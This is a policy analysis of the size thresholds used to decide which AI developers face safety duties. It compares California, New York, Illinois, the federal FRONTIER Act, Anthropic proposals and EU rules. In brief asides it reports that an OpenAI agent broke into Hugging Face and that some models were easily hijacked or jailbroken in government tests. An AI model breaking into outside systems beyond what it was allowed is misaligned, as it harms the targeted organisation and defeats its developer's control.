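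A large developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models, so high revenue does not bring a company's smaller models into scope. If Google distilled a model using 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the framework could leave that model out. The California definition also does not specify whether to count the compute a teacher model used to generate training text, whereas the European Commission's guidelines usually count it.

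### Why legislators added a revenue line

SB 53 originally relied on compute alone. In July 2025 the same committee proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million, which its earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), explains was meant "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Developers below that threshold would have had no duties. By September legislators had raised it to $500 million in response to opponents, but they had also created the lower tier so that frontier developers with less revenue kept some duties. The same round of changes removed a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030.

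Anthropic supported the bill partly because it exempted smaller companies, which Anthropic described as less likely to develop powerful models. That is a weak argument for a revenue threshold that applies only to developers already above 10^26 FLOP. A better argument is that small companies have fewer people to write frameworks and run risk assessments. The number of companies above the compute threshold will probably grow as chips get cheaper, and a revenue threshold can keep the heavier duties from spreading to all of them. But a compute threshold also becomes outdated when better methods produce dangerous models with less than 10^26 FLOP, and a revenue threshold does not address that problem.

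Revenue is also relatively easy to check. Companies already keep accounts for tax authorities and investors, and auditors can examine them without access to a model or a data centre. Under the July version of SB 53, the state should look for a future definition that lets developers tell before training whether they are covered, is simple to apply, and can be verified by outsiders. The previous year's revenue does well on the first two criteria, but it is harder for outsiders to verify when a company is private, because the public cannot see its accounts, though a state investigator could demand them.

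It is harder to determine which companies count as affiliates. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that the revenue of major investors could count. The definition depends on control, but the code's definitions do not specify how much influence amounts to control. A fund with a small stake does not control a laboratory, though a technology company with a third of the shares and several board seats might.

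Using last year's figures also creates a delay. If a developer's sales rise from $400 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027, it has only the lighter duties until January 2028. AI companies can grow this fast, and a developer could release several generations of models in that time.

### A laboratory with money but no sales

The best-known developers are well above the revenue threshold. Google and Meta exceed it through advertising alone, and OpenAI and Anthropic exceed it through AI sales. xAI, whose Grok 3 is probably above the compute threshold, merged with the social network X in March 2025, so X's advertising revenue counts towards its total.

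Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. At the 2026 chip prices estimated earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $32 million, so the laboratory could pay for about 90 runs if it spent the money on nothing else. Its training compute is not public, so it may not be a frontier developer. But a laboratory like it could train one of the most capable models in the world and still have only the lighter duties because it had no revenue.

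The laboratory has even fewer duties if it does not release its model. A developer must publish basic facts about a model only when it makes the model available to others. The duty designed for unreleased models, to regularly summarize the risks from internal use, applies only to large frontier developers, so a laboratory that does research and sells nothing is exempt however capable its model is. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called these summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release.

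The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected more broadly that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They quoted the warning from Bommasani and colleagues that small companies can make very influential models. These trade groups represent large technology companies, among others, which would gain if smaller rivals had the same duties. Their point is still correct, because a model can be dangerous before it earns any revenue.

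They cite DeepSeek as an example, but its latest models were below the compute threshold, according to an analysis of SB 53 by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Removing the revenue line would therefore not have brought those models into scope. Carnegie also reports that, in US government tests, it was far easier to hijack those models or bypass their safeguards with prompts than it was with similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

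Bommasani and colleagues' other objection is that revenue thresholds would cover companies from other industries that are only trying out AI. California's combination of revenue and compute thresholds largely answers this, because a supermarket chain or a bank has no duties until it starts training a model above 10^26 FLOP, which is too large a project to count as a trial.

Fixed thresholds can also distort the behaviour of companies near them. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* reports critics' worry that the thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". This is probably a minor problem for revenue thresholds, because few companies would turn away customers to avoid writing a safety framework. A company just under the compute threshold, however, gives up less by making its next training run slightly smaller.

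### New York's change from spending to revenue

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with a different measure of size. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and whose final training run cost more than $100 million in compute. Developers were to calculate the cost from average published US cloud prices at the start of training, so they could not lower it by using their own chips or negotiating a discount.

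The act also counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its abilities were similar to those of the frontier model it was distilled from and its compute cost more than $5 million. But the act's duties applied only to "large developers", those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up whose only frontier model was distilled from a competitor's for $10 million would have had no duties. The clause mainly covered the smaller versions that leading companies make of their own models, which are often the cheaper versions they sell most widely.

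Falling prices would also have weakened the cost floor. $100 million paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the 2024 prices behind Heim and Koessler's estimate, and pays for about 3 × 10^26 at estimated 2026 prices. Their cost estimate was on the low side, so the real amounts of compute may be smaller, but the law would still have exempted larger runs as chips got cheaper, while better methods made each run more productive.

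Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memo, which criticised the bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, addressed this criticism by aligning the act with California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with one that uses California's definitions almost word for word. The new article dropped the $100 million floor, the clause on distilled models and a ban on releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

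Hochul complained that the duties were vague, which does not explain why revenue is a better measure of size than spending on compute. New York seems to have taken California's definitions because they came with the rest of the text and would give developers one standard to follow. It is unclear whether anyone objected to the distillation clause in particular.

The change affected whether several kinds of company are covered. The hypothetical cases below assume that compute costs $32 million per 10^26 FLOP.

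| Company and model | California and amended New York | Original New York act |
|---|---|---|
| Technology group with $50 billion in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for $160 million | Heavier duties | Full duties |
| The same group distils that model, using 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for about $10 million | The group's framework need not cover the distilled model | Full duties for the distilled model |
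| Laboratory with $3 billion in funding and no sales trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for $160 million | Lighter duties | Full duties |
| Retail chain with $20 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, for $64 million | Heavier duties | No duties |
| Start-up with $50 million in revenue distils another company's frontier model for about $10 million | No duties | No duties |

A spending test comes closer than a revenue test to measuring what a developer can build, so it covers a laboratory that has no sales. A revenue test measures how much paperwork a company can afford. Neither test covers a start-up with little revenue or spending, even if its model is nearly as capable as the one it was distilled from.

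New York kept some features of its own. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and share the cost of running the state's new oversight office. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, which should help officials decide whose revenue counts toward the threshold. The office will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so outsiders can see which companies accept that they exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

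### Illinois and the price of crossing the line

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law uses the same $500 million revenue threshold but adds a more expensive duty. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the requirement that large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent. The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

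The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because leading developers offer their models across the country. That standard will hold only if Congress does not override state laws. Because all three states use the revenue threshold, any flaw in it would have to be corrected in each of them.

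The objection that a revenue threshold misses laboratories without sales is more serious in Illinois, which requires an audit. In California, a developer below the threshold avoids publishing documents that it would largely write itself. In Illinois, it also avoids the audit, which is the only regular outside check on whether a developer does what it has promised.

### California's yearly review of its definitions

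California's legislators expected the compute and revenue thresholds to become outdated. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider the standards used elsewhere. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the department may go beyond compute and revenue and propose criteria based on what models can do.

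California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definition of a covered developer. The July version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change the definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power in September, so any change now requires a new statute. A yearly review is frequent enough to keep up with falling training costs, but a bill may take most of another year to pass, and opponents can block it. New York's oversight office will also recommend changes to the state's law every year, starting in 2028.

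It is unclear whether the Department of Technology has settled on any recommendations for its first report. Meanwhile, pressure to revise the law has grown. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but it asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's revenue is already far above the threshold, so the incident supports stricter duties more than it supports changing the threshold.

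In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, with Scott Singer as lead writer. *Trust but Verify* lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It says the law is meant to produce evidence, with companies disclosing what they know about their models' risks and public bodies checking the claims. If so, exempting a well-funded laboratory is hard to defend, because the state learns least about a developer whose model nobody outside has used. The department could close this gap by recommending that a frontier developer count as large if it passes either the revenue threshold or a threshold for spending on compute. The spending threshold would bring back part of what New York repealed.

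## Spending on AI development in US federal proposals

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would measure a developer's size mainly by its AI spending. It would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, so its triggers would decide which developers have safety duties nationwide. Unlike a revenue trigger, a spending trigger can cover a well-funded laboratory with no customers. But the bill also keeps a compute threshold and a small revenue test, and either one can exempt a company that spends billions.

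### The argument for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who worked on the paper before joining the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. They object that a compute threshold forces legislators to define training, which is becoming harder. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, the repeated operations may or may not count toward the threshold. If a model keeps learning after release, running it for customers might count as training. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

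More fundamentally, they argue that many risks come from a company's activities as a whole. A spy who steals a powerful training method can use it to build dangerous models elsewhere, even if the company's own models are safe. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if none exceeds a compute threshold. A company might also own a highly capable autonomous model that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. Testing each model separately would miss what someone could do with both.

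Internal use adds to these risks. If a company uses a model with hidden faults to train new models or guard its computers, the faults can spread through everything the company builds, even before it releases anything.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drugmakers, because developers keep changing their products and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them. Regulators approve each drug separately because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. With banks, American regulators supervise the whole institution, since a badly run bank's products can become risky overnight.

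Regulating companies rather than individual models also makes some duties easier to define. If a law requires a report on each new model, someone has to decide when a modified model counts as new. A law that regulates companies could instead require each developer to report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it has found in the models it is training, storing or running.

One proposal would use annual spending on AI research and development as the trigger. Its sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Total spending includes staff, data and failed experiments, so it reflects the scale of a company's work better than the compute for one training run does. According to the proposal, this kind of trigger should also need fewer revisions, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly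 than the leading models.

Spending measures scale and is only indirectly related to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan, like Hooker, object that 10^26 FLOP has no scientific basis, but their $1 billion figure, which they offer only as an illustration, has none either. At the estimated 2026 price of $32 million for 10^26 FLOP, $1 billion would pay for about 31 training runs of that size, so a developer could train several very capable models in a year without reaching the trigger.

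In its comments on the draft report by Bommasani and colleagues, the legal research institute LawAI said that compute thresholds combined with other measures were preferable for now to thresholds based on the developer alone. It also wanted definitions that officials could update quickly and easily. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could combine compute and spending as an intermediate step, as long as its duties cover the company's activities as a whole.

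### Small spenders and divided companies

A spending trigger misses companies that build dangerous models cheaply, such as a start-up that distils another developer's model for $10 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating the largest developers might not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons.

They consider several responses to that situation. A second law could target the companies making such models, but only while there were few of them. Restrictions on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, but admit they have no very good answer overall.

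Their main reply is that the largest developers would still need their own rules, because the most advanced models will continue to create distinctive risks. That is a good reason to regulate large spenders, but regulators still could not safely ignore small ones. At Ho's central estimate of the rate of progress, an ability that only the richest developers have today could be within a start-up's budget in a year or two. A spending trigger can therefore give a government early warning of a new danger, but little control once smaller developers have the same ability.

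A large company might also try to avoid the trigger by dividing its research among several legal entities that each spend less than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect existing legal tools to address this. Banking rules already take common control of companies into account, and labour law can treat closely integrated businesses as a single employer. Few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier of AI, so an attempt to split one up would be easy to notice.

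Spending triggers work best if the statute defines control clearly. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal law, counts 25% of the voting interests as control. A technology company with 30% of the votes in a laboratory would be its affiliate, and the law would add their spending together. The FRONTIER Act also adds up the spending of affiliates but does not define control.

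The bill's definition of an affiliate is also weak because it mentions only control "through an intermediary". California's definition, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, includes direct control. Suppose a laboratory has spent $700 million on AI development and the parent company that directly owns it has spent another $500 million. Under California's wording, they would be affiliates with combined spending of $1.2 billion. Read literally, the federal wording might count only the laboratory's $700 million, below the bill's $1 billion threshold. This is probably a drafting error that Congress could fix by adding a few words.

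### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The bill's sponsors first proposed a revenue threshold. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on 4 June that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had drafted a much broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its threshold for large developers is $500 million in revenue, the same as in the three state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's rules on frontier models closely followed those laws.

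Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which measures a developer's size mostly by its spending. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Obernolte's office, cosponsor Scott Franklin argued that tying the bill to research investment would limit it to a handful of companies and spare smaller innovators. His argument supports a high threshold but does not explain the switch from revenue to spending, since the $500 million revenue threshold would also have spared most start-ups.

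The bill has three tiers, and each one adds to the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months; register and pay a fee |
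| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months | Retain a government-licensed organisation to assess whether its safety measures are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

A large developer's annual auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. A very large developer must retain a licensed organisation that also judges whether the framework is good enough. To meet that standard, precautions must reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

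The June draft would have required every large developer to retain a licensed organisation, but under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that has spent $9 billion on AI over three years needs only the annual compliance audit. The higher threshold reserves scarce expert assessors for the biggest companies, but it lets some very well-funded laboratories decide for themselves how much safety is enough.

The bill also allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power applies to all three tiers, so it covers frontier developers even if their spending is low. An emergency order would normally extend to later models trained largely on the outputs of the model it names. However, it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with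 them, so it would not stop an unconnected competitor that had distilled the model.

Developers would have to check their tier on the first day of each month, using figures for the previous 36 months. A fast-growing company would therefore move up sooner than it would in California, where the test is revenue in the previous calendar year. The long window can keep a company in its tier for up to three years after a burst of spending. Unlike the sample text by Ball and Ramakrishnan, the bill does not count planned spending, so a new laboratory with $3 billion in the bank would not count as large until it had spent $1 billion.

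The revenue figures also cover 36 months, so $50 million averages less than $17 million a year. This threshold is low enough to include most companies that sell AI services at a significant scale. It mainly exempts laboratories that spend heavily and sell almost nothing, which a spending trigger would otherwise add.

### What counts as spending

The FRONTIER Act counts any amount a company has "paid or incurred" that is attributable to developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. The amount counts regardless of how the company records it in its accounts. Otherwise, a company's choice of accounting method could determine its tier.

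Suppose a developer buys $1.5 billion of chips for training. Companies usually spread the cost of such equipment over its useful life. Over five years, the developer would record $300 million a year, or $900 million after 36 months, which is below the threshold. The bill counts the full $1.5 billion immediately, so the developer meets the spending test as soon as it buys the chips.

The bill has no rule for dividing shared costs, so the result is less clear if the developer also uses the chips to serve customers. If 40% of the chips' work is for customers, only $900 million of the purchase may be attributable to development, putting the company below the threshold again. Ball's draft counts expenses "predominantly attributable" to frontier research, so a purchase used 60% for research would probably count in full, and one used 40% for research would not count at all. This test is simpler,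 but it gives a company a reason to keep research just under half of the work on its most expensive equipment.

Ball's draft relies on accounting rules that American companies already follow, and gives a newly covered developer 120 days from when its audited accounts first show it has passed the threshold. The FRONTIER Act is harder to avoid through accounting choices, but a company would have to keep a separate count of its spending. A company that decides it is below the threshold would not have to report that count to anyone.

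In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) recommend that developers produce an itemised report that officials can audit, with reasons for each estimate and exemption. They would also count everything a developer spends on building a model, including abandoned versions and any teacher model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had recommended leaving out abandoned versions, but Casper et al. think this would create a loophole.

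DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, but some argue that this left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful "teacher" model whose outputs it used in training. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem because it adds up a company's spending on all its AI work, so nobody has to decide how much of the cost of a teacher model, or of basic research, belongs to each product. This is one of the strongest practical arguments for an entity-based trigger.

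Casper and colleagues would exclude from a spending threshold any work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing whether a model could threaten national security, so that the threshold does not discourage it. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on both security and evaluation, so a developer that had spent $980 million could qualify as large under the bill by spending another $20 million on safety tests. The bill's simpler rule is probably better at this scale, because excluding safety work would encourage companies to relabel ordinary research as safety research, and few developers spending around $1 billion would cut their tests to avoid an annual audit.

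Casper and colleagues also recommend separate triggers for cost and compute, so that exceeding either one is enough. Cost and compute can diverge. For example, training text written by people is expensive but uses no computing power, whereas generating it with a model takes a lot of computing power and little money. With separate triggers, a developer would not escape the law through an error or a trick in only one count. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer counts as large only if it exceeds the compute, spending and revenue thresholds, so it can avoid that classification by staying below any one of them.

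### Three companies under the different triggers

Three hypothetical companies show how much the choice of trigger matters. All of their AI spending is on frontier research. The first has spent $4 billion over 36 months, has $30 million in revenue, and has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The second has spent $12 billion, but its most compute-intensive model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The third has spent $700 million over 36 months, earns $600 million a year, and has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

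| Company | California's law | FRONTIER Act | Ball's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion spent, $30 million in revenue | Lighter duties | Lowest tier | Included |
| $12 billion spent, best model at 6 × 10^25 FLOP | No duties | No duties | Included |
| $700 million spent, $600 million in annual revenue | Heavier duties | Lowest tier | Not included |

A company that spends $4 billion on AI development meets the FRONTIER Act's spending test four times over, but it doesn't count as large if its revenue is too low. It then needs no safety framework or audit and doesn't have to report on risks from internal use. The revenue test is hard to justify in this case, because such a company can afford a safety framework.

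The outcome might also depend on how officials interpret "gross revenues", which the bill does not define. If the company kept $1 billion in the bank at 4% interest, it would earn $40 million a year. If that interest counted as revenue, the total would rise to $70 million and the company would qualify as large without selling anything more.

The second company has no duties under the bill because it has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and the emergency powers do not apply to it either. Such a company would be unusual, since a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP costs only about $19 million at the estimated 2026 price. But a developer could spend most of its money on data, experiments and many smaller models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that a group of small models could be dangerous. A company that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer, but its safety framework only has to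 cover models above the compute threshold.

The compute threshold is still useful because the bill counts spending on AI of any kind. A carmaker could pass $1 billion by developing software for self-driving cars, but the bill would not cover it unless it also trained a very large general-purpose model. Ball's draft has no compute threshold and instead counts only research that aims, expressly or foreseeably, at broad abilities comparable to or beyond those of a typical person. A company could dispute that description of its work much more easily than a compute figure.

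The third company would have fewer duties than it has now. It counts as large under California law because its revenue exceeds $500 million, but its AI spending is too low for the second federal tier. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The company would therefore lose its state duty to publish and follow a safety framework, and no federal duty would replace it.

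### Thresholds that officials can only raise

The bill creates the position of Under Secretary for AI Security in the Department of Commerce. The Under Secretary may raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is justified and publish the reasons. Any change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation is published.

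The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds without waiting for Congress, to remove harmless companies that pass them as AI budgets grow. But better training methods are a reason to lower the thresholds. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency and to choose the level that best includes developers who present catastrophic risk, but only Congress could adopt a level lower than the existing one.

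Inflation would slightly lower the real value of the dollar thresholds. At 3% a year, $1 billion would be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years, a very small change compared with the gains in training efficiency.

Raising the compute threshold would have wider effects than raising the dollar amounts. A developer whose models no longer exceeded the threshold would have no duties under the bill, and the Secretary of Commerce could no longer issue emergency orders against those models. The ban on state rules would still apply, because it protects AI developers of any size. The Under Secretary could therefore leave a company with no federal or state duties on catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act sets no end date for its ban, whereas the June draft would have ended its override of state laws after three years.

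### Anthropic's proposals

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a policy framework with a much lower compute threshold. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. These models would need independent safety tests, and the government could delay or block a dangerous release (Quartz, 2026).

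A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $3 million at the estimated 2026 price, so in practice company size would decide most cases. A company needs to meet only one of the two dollar tests, so the proposal would cover a laboratory with large research spending and no sales, as well as the hypothetical company that spent $12 billion without training a model above 10^26 FLOP. A start-up that distilled a dangerous model for $10 million would still be exempt.

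In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can act before the courts review the final order. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company said it would rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough.

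Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined further legislation in November, including outside testing and government power to block risky training. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control, often by burdening smaller competitors. A spending threshold of $1 billion partly answers this objection, because it exempts start-ups and places the duties on companies like Anthropic. It answers the objection less well for a competitor that has only just passed the threshold, since Anthropic can more easily afford testing and audits.

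### Progress in Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was referred to two House committees, the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9925 (119th)*, 2026). In late August, one of its cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was still pressing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. After the Hugging Face break-in, he also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

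By September, attention had moved to the Senate, where Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were working on another AI safety bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, quoted sources who considered it the only such bill with a chance of passing before 2027. The FRONTIER Act appears to still be in committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

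## Number of users as a trigger

A user trigger depends on what happens after a model's release, whereas a company knows its training compute, revenue and spending even if nobody outside has used its latest model. The rationale for counting users is that the same fault does more harm when more people encounter it. The EU's AI Act lists user numbers among the criteria for designating a model. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, uses them to determine which services have the heaviest duties. In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).

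### Harms that grow with use

If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million, this happens about once every three years at 1,000 conversations a day, but 100 times a day at 100 million. A model's faults also spread to the products built on it. If thousands of employers screen applicants with tools built on the same model, a person whom one tool wrongly rejects will probably have trouble with the others too.

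Röttger and colleagues, in their study of reach for the Joint Research Centre, are mostly concerned with bias. A chatbot that leans slightly towards one political position, or misleads people about climate change, may have little effect in any one conversation but could shift public opinion over millions of them, even if the model is not especially capable. Röttger and colleagues think such harms are almost certainly happening already, though they expect them to be less severe than those from dangerous capabilities. They argue that harm could build up in this way, but do not measure how far any chatbot has changed people's views.

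A trigger based on the number of users works poorly for a single misuse that could kill many people. More users make it more likely that one of them is malicious, but someone planning a biological attack would look for the most useful model, even if few people used it. The trigger doesn't work at all for a model used or tested only inside the company that developed it, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, because there are no outside users to count.

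User numbers are also a poor measure of how people use a model. Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue against compute thresholds in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* by comparing large pickup trucks driven carefully at 10 mph with small Fiats driven at 90 mph by inexperienced teenagers. The comparison also applies to user numbers. A model that helps run a power grid, for example, might have only a dozen users. Röttger and colleagues leave such critical uses out of their study.

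### The AI Act's user criteria

Annex XIII of the AI Act has two criteria on users. The first is whether a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Commission must presume once the model has been available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The second is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

The business criterion is based on availability, so it may count companies that never use the model. A large cloud provider might pass the threshold of 10,000 business users on the day it adds a model to its catalogue. But the resulting presumption settles only one of the seven criteria, and the Commission would still have to decide whether to designate the model.

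Reach alone would probably not be enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk under the EU AI Act. Recital 111 says a model can qualify through either high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to its reach. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. A mediocre chatbot with 50 million users would seem to qualify under the recital but probably not under the definition. Röttger and colleagues consider a reach criterion legally feasible, but propose it as one factor among several.

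The duties that follow designation also fit these harms poorly. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties. The draft's four main risks all came from advanced capabilities, while risks to democracy and non-discrimination were secondary. Protecting a model's parameters from theft doesn't reduce political bias in a chatbot that anyone can already use. The duty to assess risks is more adaptable, since a developer could test for bias as well as dangerous capabilities.

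Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for instance by typing prompts. They exclude people who only read text it generated, because otherwise almost every internet user would count. Each company offering a model would report how many people in the EU had sent it more than a set number of requests in a given month, even if another company had developed the model. The regulator would add up the reported numbers for each model.

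Under one proposal, companies with a few thousand users would probably have to report, which would bring in hundreds of companies. The number of users would probably affect a model's classification only once it reached millions. The proposal gives no exact thresholds because very little public information exists on how many people use each model. It suggests collecting reports for several months before choosing the numbers. It also leaves open whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand such reports.

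Because the Act regulates models, users have to be counted per model, not per product such as ChatGPT. This rules out surveys, since most people don't know which version they are using. A company could also keep each model below a threshold by dividing its users among several. Updated versions of one model would probably count together under the Commission's guidelines, but models trained separately would not.

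### How the Digital Services Act counts

Under the DSA, online platforms and search engines must publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months. If the figure reaches 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population, the Commission designates the service as "very large". The service then has four months to comply with additional duties. The Commission can also request figures or use any other information available to it (Garot, *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*).

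In a case brought by the online retailer Zalando, the EU's General Court held in 2025 that a platform must count people who see its content as users, even if they never register or buy anything. A company should avoid counting the same person twice and leave out bots where possible. It may also ignore accidental visits, but the shortest visit that counts can range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service.

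Zalando argued that user numbers are a poor measure of danger and that companies were counting in different ways. The court upheld the threshold, and Zalando has appealed. The court also considered overcounting harmless, because designation depends only on whether a service reaches 45 million users. That reasoning is convincing for a service far above the threshold, but the games platform Roblox declared 46.6 million users, so an overcount of less than 4% would have changed the result.

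Companies have a reason to report low user numbers, because designation brings costly duties and the annual supervisory fee rises with the number of users. When Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, the General Court allowed the Commission to rely on outside estimates but annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had not set its counting method in a delegated act. The court gave it a year to do that, and the Commission appealed. In February, Brandstätter and Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had made setting the method a lower priority (*EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers*, 2026). PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the Commission publishes companies' figures without endorsing how they calculated them.

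Still, a threshold of 45 million users does not become outdated when training methods improve, as a compute threshold can. A service can also lose its designation if its audience shrinks, whereas the AI Act's compute presumption does not lapse when a model loses users. The Commission ended the designation of the video site Stripchat in May 2025, and the additional duties stopped four months later.

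### ChatGPT's designation

OpenAI publishes figures only for ChatGPT's search function. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the two earliest figures, and OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest.

| Period or date | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| As of 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
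| Six months to September 2025 | About 120 million |
| Figure declared before designation in August 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

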